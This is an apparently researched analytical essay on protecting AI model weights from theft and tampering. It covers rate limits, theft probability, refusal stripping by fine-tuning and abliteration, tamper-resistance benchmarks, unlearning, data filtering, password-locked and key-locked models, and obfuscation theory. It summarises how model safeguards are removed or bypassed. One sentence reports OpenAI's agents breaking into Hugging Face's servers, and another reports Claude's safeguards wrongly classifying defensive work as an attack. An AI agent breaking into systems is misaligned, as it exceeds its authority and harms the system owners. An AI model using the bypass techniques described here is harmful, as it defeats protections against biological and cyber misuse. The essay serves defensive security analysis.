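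Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to. RAND's May 2024 press release gives her some support. It listed seven priorities, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and insider-threat programmes, and RAND said companies could achieve all of them within a year. Two and a half years later, the reported ratings were still no higher than level 3.

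### How much time a limit on outgoing data buys

Weights are unusually large for a secret, which makes them harder to steal than a password. If every connection out of the system that holds them has a strict speed limit, a thief needs a long time to copy out the whole file.

Let $S$ be the size of the file in bytes and $r$ the limit in bits per second. If the thief can compress the file by a factor $c$ and use $n$ exits at once, the transfer takes

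$$t = \frac{8S}{c\,n\,r}$$

seconds. With the illustrative figures of one terabyte ($10^{12}$ bytes) and one exit limited to 1 megabit per second, $t$ is 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 loses some quality but cuts the time to about 23 days. A second exit halves that again, to less than 12.

The full 93 days would probably outlast the first two types of attacker in RAND's table, who have days or weeks, but an agency with a year can wait. The limit works against that agency only if somebody notices the transfer and stops it, and it doesn't work at all against someone who can walk out with a disk.

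RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. Both views seem plausible, depending on the size of the service. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 words of plain English each second. At 20 words per second per conversation, that supports roughly 1,000 simultaneous conversations, which is ample for a research group. A public service with 100,000 simultaneous conversations would need 100 such exits, and a thief who controlled all of them could remove the terabyte in about 22 hours. Images, video and large code files would need more capacity.

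An intruder who takes over the machine that enforces a software limit may be able to turn the limit off. RAND calls for limits enforced by hardware at level 4 because it no longer trusts software assurances at critical points against state attackers.

### How the risk grows over time

A small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of theft is $p$ each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft in $Y$ years is

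$$P = 1 - (1-p)^Y .$$

With an illustrative $p$ of 5%, this comes to about 14% over three years and 23% over five. Nobody has published a reliable value of $p$ for any AI company, and we can't derive one from RAND's feasibility scores because they are for single steps against a weakly defended target.

Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive, which also makes a constant $p$ doubtful. If the yearly chance were 5%, then 10%, then 15%, the chance over all three years would be about 27%.

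A company can turn the formula around to ask how long it can rely on secrecy. If it will tolerate a total chance of theft of $\varepsilon$, the longest period is

$$Y_{\max} = \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

If the weights have a 5% chance of being stolen each year, a company that accepts a 10% chance in total can rely on secrecy for about two years. A company that accepts only 1%, perhaps because the model could help someone start an epidemic, can rely on it for about ten weeks, which is less time than most companies would want to sell a model.

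### The cost of assuming the worst

Assuming from the start that every adversary has the weights might seem safest, and it has almost no downside for the patient records, because their protection doesn't depend on secret weights.

Assuming that the adversary can read the weights can require large sacrifices when a model has dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had assumed that everyone could read the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, it could not have relied on its classifiers and customer checks to block access to the dangerous capabilities. It would have had to remove the capabilities, find a way to lock them inside the weights file, or not train the model at all. The gene-therapy group might then have lost a tool that would help it treat patients, even if no one ever stole the weights.

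Trying to keep the weights secret from everybody also has drawbacks, mainly that it slows work down. RAND warns that level 4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Rosen's list of improvements includes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research ideas at the two highest levels would change how a whole organisation works. Protecting weights should be less disruptive, because a company can keep them on a few servers, whereas ideas are also in people's heads and conversations.

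A company can reduce these costs by matching protection to each model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 as having ASL-3 protections in February 2026, which include controls against weight theft, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had the lighter ASL-2 protections. This approach makes sense as long as the company has measured the models' capabilities correctly, because it can't add protection to weights that have already leaked.

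### A decision rule

A designer can treat the weights as secret from a particular adversary if all of these conditions hold:

1. The developer has not published the weights or put a copy on hardware that the adversary, or someone likely to help them, controls.
2. The adversary's operational capacity is no higher than the security level of the least secure place that holds a copy.
3. The chance of a leak that reaches this adversary stays below the company's chosen limit for as long as the secret matters.

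If any of them fails, the entry for that adversary should be $W = \text{read}$, and the design has to work without secrecy.

The second condition needs an honest assessment, preferably by outsiders. Based on the reported ratings, OpenAI and Anthropic can reasonably treat their weights as secret from amateurs and professional opportunists. Whether they can do so for criminal syndicates and insiders is borderline. Neither company should rely on secrecy against a capable state.

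The third condition has to include leaks caused by someone other than the adversary. A student with $1,000 can't break into Anthropic, but a criminal who can might post the weights online. A state that steals weights for its own use has good reason to keep them to itself, so the student may be less likely to get them after a theft by a state than after one by a hacktivist.

The period ends when the file would no longer give the adversary anything they couldn't get elsewhere, for example because someone has published an equally capable model, whether or not the company has retired its own. The blog post's author thinks that openly available models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Mythos 5. If that is true of a particular dangerous capability, keeping Mythos 5's weights secret no longer does much to contain it. The company should test that capability specifically, since two models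 with similar overall scores can differ a lot in a single area such as virology.

Under the rule, the company can treat the weights as secret from the hospital's outside user and authorised customer, as long as it hosts the model itself and the risk of a leak stays within its limit. The plug-in's author has up to $50,000 and six months, which is more than an opportunist has but much less than a syndicate has. The company can reasonably assume the weights are secret from the author too if it really is close to level 3. If the company later installs the model on the hospital's own servers, the customer's entry changes to "read" unless the hardware prevents it, and the company has to assess everyone else against the hospital's security instead of its own.

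The state's entry stays at "read" in either case. That requires nothing new for the patient records. For the virus-design capability, the company must either use a control that still works on the state's own copy or leave the capability out of the model. If it does neither, its threat model should state that it accepts the risk.

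## Safeguards trained into weights the adversary holds

A stolen copy of a hosted model keeps only the safeguards trained into its weights. A developer who publishes a model can ship a content filter with it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated users.

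### Refusal training hides a capability

Developers usually teach a model to refuse after it has learned biology from an enormous body of text. They give it dangerous requests and reward it for declining, which changes the model's answers but leaves most of what it learned in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities. A little more fine-tuning on a related task brings the hidden capability back.

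An adversary who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* using gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. They trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it did as well as before on difficult science questions.

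Another kind of tampering, called abliteration, takes fewer resources. It edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal. In May 2026 the Financial Times, working with the safety group Alice, used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called abliteration a known challenge for all open models and said it evaluates its models before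 launch.

The test showed that the altered models would answer, but not that the answers would work. It also showed how little skill an adversary needs. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that month that removing these safeguards used to take time and deep expertise. By September an adversary didn't have to remove them personally, because a start-up had launched a version of GLM-5.3, a strong Chinese open model, with the refusals already removed, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026).

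### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that later tampering fails. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 of them in *A Few Steps Further*. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful answers, and others try to make harmful training wreck its general abilities, so that the adversary ends up with something useless. One common approach is to choose weights $\theta$ that stay safe under the worst change the developer has prepared for. In simplified form, the developer solves

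$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ L(\theta + \delta),$$

where $L$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does ordinary work well, and $\Delta$ is a set of limited changes to the model. Other defences simulate a short attack during training and prepare the model for that.

But the adversary doesn't have to stay inside $\Delta$ or stop training when the simulated attack stops. The developer has to fix $\theta$ before release, and the adversary can then look at $\theta$ and decide how long to train.

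Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens if the adversary keeps training. They applied six defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, then trained each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples at each of three step sizes, for a total of 72 runs. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the model's replies were for harmful requests. In all 72 runs, the score was higher after this training than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1, at the largest step size, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

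One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the Zephyr model, though a longer attack might still have worked. VAA also cut Zephyr's accuracy on general questions from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. The researchers varied only the length of the attack and used one set of harmful examples, so a more inventive adversary could probably do better.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for stronger attacks in *TamperBench*. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open models of up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a broad knowledge test. Without that limit, the results would be hard to interpret, because a badly damaged model may agree to everything without being much help. One attack on Qwen3-8B, for example, cut its score from 59% to 18%. Even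 with the limit, all 21 models reached a harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Results for two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion weights, were about the same or worse.

Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. The most resistant, trained with TAR, lowered the worst result by 0.12. Before any tampering, it scored 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

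These defences do better against a very small attack. When Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps and made 2% of the data harmful, retuning a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help customers, whose ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Against the full-strength attack, no setting of the two defences they retuned brought the score below 0.82.

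### A component the adversary may not replace

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report much better numbers in *Gradient Immunity*, and their threat model explains a good deal of the difference. Training works by sending a signal, the gradient, back through the model to tell each weight which way to move. They add a fixed layer near the end of the model that blocks this signal for harmful examples. If $h$ is the row of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one word, the layer computes

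$$O(h) = (h W h^{\top})\, h .$$

The defense uses a symmetric matrix $W$ chosen so that $hW$ is almost zero for the collected harmful examples. Every term of the gradient through this layer contains $hW$, so training on those examples leaves the earlier weights almost unchanged. In practice, the defense uses a threshold on the size of $hW$ to select which examples to block. A second component undoes the layer's rescaling, so the model's answers stay the same.

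In all six tests, harmful fine-tuning left the attack success rate unchanged from before release. On the hardest dataset, Llama's rate stayed at 3.5%, while the unprotected version's rose to 78%. On that dataset, the gate also blocked 31% of safe examples for Llama and 21% for Qwen. The defenders' own collection of harmful examples covered the data the attacker trained on, an advantage real defenders would lack.

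The threat model assumes an attacker with a single processor and about 100 harmful examples, and it excludes any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected component. Nothing enforces that exclusion on the adversary's own copy. The two added components cancel each other out, so none of the model's ability depends on them. Huang and colleagues suggest merging them with neighbouring calculations so that removing them would take real work, but in their experiments they assume that the component stays in place.

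They justify the exclusion partly by saying that an attacker with much greater resources could train or heavily repurpose another model instead, which would make protecting this one less relevant. The point about training doesn't apply to most real adversaries. Renting one processor for a day costs perhaps $100, while training a leading model from scratch costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Somebody with $50,000 can afford many attempts to remove a component, but not to train a comparable model.

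Repurposing an existing model is much more realistic. But if another open model is good enough, the attacker with one processor will use it too, and the defence stops no one. If no such model exists, replacing the component is the obvious thing to try. The exclusion is reasonable only when replacing the component takes more resources than using another model, so a designer who relies on it has to estimate what each would take.

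### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to suppress particular knowledge in a finished model while preserving the rest. If it really removed the knowledge, stripping the refusals would gain the adversary nothing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why it usually falls short. Let $S$ be the model's score on the forbidden subject and $g$ the gradient from the adversary's training data. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the score by roughly

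$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\, \langle \nabla S,\, g \rangle .$$

Ordinary unlearning lowers $S$ but does not limit the right-hand side, so a model can score near zero on the forbidden subject and still learn it quickly.

Researchers applied four unlearning methods to a small model, using some of a benchmark's facts about 20 invented authors, and then trained it on other facts about the same people. On a measure of how readily the model reproduces the facts, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with one method, NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another, RMU. The model had never seen these facts before, so the test shows how easily an unlearned model learns new facts about a forbidden subject, not how much old knowledge returns.

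Li and colleagues propose their own defence, which pushes selected units inside the model into a range where they barely respond to training. They report that it resists relearning better than earlier methods. Like the threat model in *Gradient Immunity*, their definition of success covers only a stated class of attacks, but an adversary who holds the weights is not limited to that class.

### Leaving the knowledge out

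An adversary cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep biothreat knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. A program checked every document for keywords taken from biothreat-related papers, and a small classifier could then judge the content of documents with two or more matches. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword filter caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

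The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. This was more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

Filtering the data from the start also helps against theft in a way that the other defences may not, because the company never creates a dangerous version of the model. A company that adds a defence at the end of training probably keeps the undefended weights somewhere, and a thief could take those.

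The main weakness of filtering is that the missing knowledge still exists outside the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant text into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieved text. Current models routinely search the literature, as the hospital's does, so a designer can't assume that a model is limited to the knowledge in its weights. Filtering should work best for knowledge that is hard to find in writing.

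Filtering also has to be thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and found no substantial difference in biological ability. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a great deal from the remaining half. Casper and colleagues conclude from these and other studies that filtering can work for a whole scientific field but does little for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity.

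Removing a whole field is a problem for the hospital. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from a collection belonging to WMDP-Bio, a test that uses harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Viral vector research is one of the test's six topics. A model filtered this way might be safe to publish but of little use to a gene-therapy group.

### Making the stolen answers unreliable

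*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that the adversary will remove the model's refusals and tries to make the modified model's answers unreliable. Its training method simulates abliteration, a technique for removing refusals, and teaches the model, only in that state, to give fluent answers with a critical element wrong. Other training preserves the model's normal behaviour. The result resembles a backdoor, except that the developer plants it and the adversary's tampering triggers it.

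One test of the mechanism used a harmless marker phrase. A model that learned the phrase under simulated tampering produced it in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and in 99.98% afterwards. A model that learned it through ordinary training produced it in 78.31% of replies before the attack and in 0.14% afterwards.

Seven of the eight defended models met criteria set in advance. After abliteration, an AI judge found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the undefended versions. The strongest case was Qwen3-14B, where 89.9% of answers had fatal flaws with the defence and 18.6% without it. If testing one answer in a laboratory costs $10,000 and flaws occur independently, the expected cost of reaching an answer from this model without a fatal flaw is $10{,}000/0.101$, or about $99,000, with the defence and $10{,}000/0.814$,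 or about $12,000, without it.

Real flaws aren't independent, and an adversary can compare answers before starting any laboratory work. Russinovich combined 64 answers to each question and recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 questions from Qwen3-14B, but for 15 of 24 from the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

The defence also assumes that no undefended version of the model is public and that the adversary has no independent source of correct information. To test the defence without the second assumption, Russinovich trained the attacked Qwen3-14B on 100 answers from a different model with its refusals already removed. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. Training on deliberately false answers repaired nothing, so the improvement came from the information itself. Adversaries can now borrow answers from thousands of altered models.

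Wrong answers about dangerous chemistry aren't necessarily safe. An audit found a potential increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of outputs that were flawed even without the defence. Someone who innocently downloads an altered copy could also receive false answers stated with confidence, and Russinovich says developers would have to disclose the defence.

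### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested what an adversary could do with it without its safeguards. They assumed the adversary had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology with access to a web browser and, separately, on hacking exercises.

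OpenAI's "High" threshold for concern is roughly that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3, an OpenAI model below that threshold, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On a set of outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the altered model's level on most of the biology tests.

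Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond those models. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The method is still useful, but the result is dated. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that frontier models were well below High in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Open models have advanced too. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open model Kimi K3 outperformed Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software from scratch. A developer releasing a model of that strength can't cite the gpt-oss result and has to run the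 test again against today's open models.

### The cost of restoring the capability

With enough fine-tuning on enough data, an adversary can undo the safeguards of any model, so Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. How onerous is sufficient depends on what else the adversary could do. Let $C_{\text{copy}}$ be the cost of getting a working capability out of the copy, including the cost of defeating its safeguards, and let $C_{\text{alt}}$ be the cost of the cheapest other source of equal quality. Having the copy saves the adversary

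$$D = \max(0,\ C_{\text{alt}} - C_{\text{copy}}) .$$

If $D$ is zero, the copy gives no advantage. If $D$ is positive, the safeguard still stops adversaries whose budget is below $C_{\text{copy}}$.

In an example with invented figures, an adversary has $50,000 and wants help designing a virus. No open model provides that help, and the cheapest alternative is to pay a corrupt specialist $80,000.

| Safeguard in the weights | Cost using the copy | Cheapest route | Can the adversary afford it? |
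|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | $500 | The copy, at $500 | Yes |
| Tamper-resistant training | $5,000 | The copy, at $5,000 | Yes |
| Filtered training data | $200,000 | The specialist, at $80,000 | No |

Tamper-resistant training makes the copy ten times as expensive, which would stop somebody with $1,000 but not this adversary. Filtering makes the copy worthless to this adversary. The comparison should also include the risk of getting caught, which makes hiring a specialist less attractive than it looks on price alone, because a specialist might call the police and a model on a private machine won't.

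The good result for filtering rests on four assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The budget is bounded.** A state with $10 million can pay any price in the table.
- **The adversary has no suitable training data.** Most of the $200,000 would go on assembling it. If someone publishes a ready-made collection, the cost might fall to $10,000.
- **The adversary can't retrieve the missing knowledge.** If the copy can read what it needs in published papers, the cost might be $3,000.
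- **No better open model exists.** If another developer publishes an equally capable model with only refusal training, the alternative costs $500, and so does the cheapest route in every row.

In the last case the safeguard no longer achieves anything, but releasing the model no longer adds much danger either. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss. Developers can abuse this reasoning, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model adds 5% to what adversaries can do, each looks harmless, but ten in a row add 63%. A developer should therefore also compare its model with a fixed baseline.

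### What open weights are good for

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reported that they argued open models make advanced AI more accessible and help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

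Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is a good example in the companies' favor. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, it used open models in its investigation because Claude's safeguards had wrongly classified the work as an attack. Open weights also let outsiders check developers' claims. *TamperBench* and *A Few Steps Further* both depended on open weights. A hospital can also run an open model without sending patient data anywhere.

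The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, however, warns that guardrails can probably be removed from every open model, which could make a bad release catastrophically irreversible. The conflict is smaller than it looks for biology, because most users of an open model don't need virology. A developer that filters it out thoroughly can keep most of the benefits, and the gene-therapy group can use a hosted model instead. There may be no such compromise for cybersecurity, because Hugging Face needed much the same skills as an attacker would. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can separate defensive skills from offensive ones.

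## Capabilities locked with a secret key

Thorough filtering takes virology away from everyone, including the gene-therapy group. Some researchers hope to avoid this by publishing one set of weights in which the virology works only with a secret key. Anyone, including an adversary, could download the file and use the model's ordinary abilities. The hospital would have the key, so it could run the full model on its own machines.

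### Removable checks and necessary keys

A secret key can lock a capability in two ways. Either the model can already do the restricted task and some code checks the key before allowing it, or the key supplies something the calculation needs. An adversary running their own copy can remove the check in the first case, but in the second they still have to obtain or replace what the key supplies.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a system that checks each request for a secret key. Khan fine-tuned models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights to answer normally when a request includes the key and to print a block marker otherwise. Extra code just before the last layer scrambles the model's internal state when the key is missing, and in normal service the server returns only the marker. In Khan's tests, users without the key got nothing useful. But Khan assumes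 that nobody can bypass the extra code, and adversaries who run their own copy of the model can leave it out. The only remaining barrier is then the model's training to print the marker, which a little more training can probably undo.

In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a key that the model needs to work properly. They find a small set of weights that the model depends on heavily, set them to zero in the distributed file, and keep the original values as the key. Without the key, accuracy on an image test with 100 categories fell to 1.02%, about the same as guessing. An adversary can't unlock the model by deleting code, because the original values aren't in the file. They suggest that cracking a multi-layer network could take a supercomputer millions of years. But an adversary only needs values that work about as well as the originals, and might be able to find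 them through further training. The lock also disables the whole model, so the public can't use any of it without the key.

### What cryptography allows

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that people can run it but can't understand its code. Perfect obfuscation would make even a simple check impossible to remove, because the adversary couldn't find it.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no method can obfuscate every program to a standard they called the "virtual black box". This standard requires that whatever an adversary can efficiently learn from the obfuscated code, they could also efficiently learn by sending the program inputs and reading its outputs. The paper constructs programs that fail this standard however they are rewritten, because an adversary can quickly reconstruct the original source code from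 any working version but learns almost nothing about it from queries alone. It also constructs encryption schemes that are secure in normal use, but whose secret key can be recovered by anyone who holds a program that encrypts with it.

These programs are contrived, and the proof leaves room for narrower or weaker kinds of obfuscation. *Lockable Obfuscation* (Goyal, Koppula and Waters, 2017) showed how to hide a message inside a program $P$ so that running it on an input $x$ outputs the message only if $P(x)$ equals a secret lock value. *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) independently presented a similar method. Both proofs assume that certain systems of linear equations are hard to solve when small errors are added. Kluczniak notes that the technique covers only "evasive" functions, which reject nearly every input that anyone without the secret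 could find. A company could hide the virology weights as the message, but opening the lock would leave them unprotected in the memory of the key holder's computer, just as decrypting them would.

Indistinguishability obfuscation covers far more programs. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to achieve this for all programs of practical size from four assumptions about hard problems. The guarantee sounds weak, but a standard argument shows that it is enough to lock a capability:

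1. The company picks a secret key $K$ of $n$ bits. A pseudorandom generator $G$ stretches it into a random-looking string $v = G(K)$ of $2n$ bits. The program runs the full model if the user supplies a key $k$ with $G(k) = v$, and the public model otherwise.
2. If the company had used a truly random $v$ instead, nobody without $K$ could efficiently tell the difference. That is what makes $G$ pseudorandom.
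3. There are $2^{2n}$ possible strings, and $G$ can produce at most $2^n$ of them, so a random $v$ almost certainly has no key. The full model then never runs, and the program gives the same outputs as one that contains only the public model.
4. Obfuscation makes those last two programs indistinguishable, once the company has padded them to the same size.

Somebody without the key therefore can't tell the locked model from one that never had the capability, let alone extract the capability.

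Nobody can run this construction on anything close to the size of a language model. According to *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), even much lighter cryptographic methods, which hide the weights or the user's input during a calculation, take orders of magnitude more computing resources than ordinary use. Locks that are practical for language models rely on training instead and come without such a proof.

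### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest trained lock is a password that the user types into the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) trained models to perform well when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent. They then tried to restore the locked ability without the password, to see whether safety testers could uncover a model's hidden abilities.

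Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password, so someone who unlocks chemistry might also unlock virology.

An adversary who can't write good examples can let the model try repeatedly and reward correct answers. This often worked too, but it did poorly when the model's visible behaviour was so weak that its attempts almost never succeeded, as in mathematics.

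Greenblatt and colleagues added these locks to finished models, which might have made them weaker. In a small test with models of 18 million weights, they trained the lock in from the beginning. Unlocking still worked, but it took two to four times as much data. The ability stays in weights that the adversary can train, and the password only controls when the model shows it.

### Tiered Language Models

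El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, put the key into the arrangement of the weights. A Tiered Language Model has one set of numbers and two ways to arrange them. The published arrangement gives the public model, and a secret permutation of about 5% of the weights gives the restricted one. The company builds it as follows:

1. It randomly pairs up small components in different layers. Some are attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier words, and most are single neurons. Applying the key swaps the two members of each pair. In the smaller of the two models that El Feghali and colleagues trained, the key consisted of 2 pairs of heads and 878 pairs of neurons.
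2. It trains the model from scratch on public text in both arrangements. The swappable weights, $S$, learn only from the keyed runs, while all the others learn from both. The public arrangement has no control over $S$, so it learns to manage without relying on it much.
3. It applies the key and trains $S$ on the private data, with all other weights frozen. This training minimises

$$L(\theta_S) = L_{\text{priv}}(\theta_S) + \beta\, R(\theta_S),$$

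where $L_{\text{priv}}$ measures the keyed model's errors on the private data and $R$ measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were before. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts.

4. It publishes the weights in the public arrangement and sends the key to authorised users.

The company can't skip the second step and lock a model it already has. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary model, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the training computation, but training the keyed arrangement only every twentieth step adds about 5%. The smaller tiered model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality on public text.

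The experiments used models with 180 million and 650 million weights. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens. In its public arrangement, without the key, it showed no improvement in Spanish and no loss in English. Training on instructions raised the keyed model's win rate on an instruction-following test from about 50% to above 85%, and lowered the public model's to about 15%. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and could recall none without it.

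The lock protects only what the private training adds. If the public text covers virology, the model will learn it in the second step under either arrangement. The company would first have to filter virology out of the public text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and could then use the removed documents as the private data.

### Attacks on the tiered models

El Feghali and colleagues first tried the kind of attack that defeats passwords. They fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half. It learned the first half within a few passes but got none of the second half right, even after 100 passes. A model that had never seen any of the biographies had the same result.

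This result is probably better than a password lock would have given, but random facts are an easy case for the defender because knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help an attacker work out another's. Learning some virology does make the rest easier to learn. If the weights in $S$ make virology easier to relearn, this test would not have detected it.

In another test, the attacker started with part of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the correct swaps, and then rose steeply. Guessing the whole key is infeasible, since even the smaller model's key is about 48,000 bits long. But a large number of possible keys doesn't by itself make a lock secure. A newspaper cryptogram has about $2^{88}$ possible keys, and people solve it by hand because partly correct guesses produce recognisable words.

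An adversary might find similar clues here. Joint training makes the keyed arrangement good at predicting ordinary English, so the adversary could try swaps and keep any that improve those predictions. Private training also tends to leave the swappable neurons with smaller weights. Given the number of components to pick, a simple detector used this difference to identify them with an F1 score of about 0.54, where 1 is perfect, but it did not determine which components swap with each other. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a structured search for the permutation and have no cryptographic proof of security.

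Both the fine-tuning and the partial-key tests used the 180-million-weight model. Leading models are roughly a thousand times larger or more, and neither of the two tiered models could help with anything dangerous. Tests on such small models therefore can't show whether 5% of the weights can hold a whole scientific skill, whether that skill stays out of the public arrangement in a large model, or how quickly a capable public model could relearn it. A model that already understands molecular biology has far less to learn than one that can barely follow instructions.

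A simpler alternative is to publish the ordinary model and give authorised users an adapter, a small file of additional weights. El Feghali and colleagues found that an adapter, with 1% as many weights as the model, learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement did. They prefer the permutation because it is much smaller (about 266 kilobytes for a model of 100 billion weights, compared with 1.9 gigabytes) and because serving many adapters is cumbersome. But an adapter keeps the private knowledge out of the public file, so no attack on that file can extract it. For dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a virus, that protection seems to justify the larger file.

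### Three games for weight release

Yang and colleagues wanted schemes for publishing protected weights to have exact security definitions. In their setup, a company trains weights $W$ and publishes a transformed version $W'$. Users run $W'$ with a procedure called $\text{Run}'$, which must give the same answers as running $W$ normally with $\text{Run}$. They define security through three games that an adversary should almost never win, or in the last case should win no more often than by guessing:

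- In the weight-recovery game, the adversary receives $W'$ and has to produce something very close to $W$.
- In the efficient-inference game, the adversary receives $W'$ and an input $x$, and has to produce the right answer for less than the cost of $\text{Run}'$. This suits schemes that deliberately make the published version slow, so that people will pay for the fast one.
- In the indistinguishability game, the adversary sees two different sets of original weights and one published version, and has to say which set it came from.

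Taken literally, the indistinguishability game is too easy for the adversary. The published version must give the same answers as its original, so anyone who has the resources to run it can compare its answers with those of the two candidates. The definition is useful only if the adversary lacks the resources to run it.

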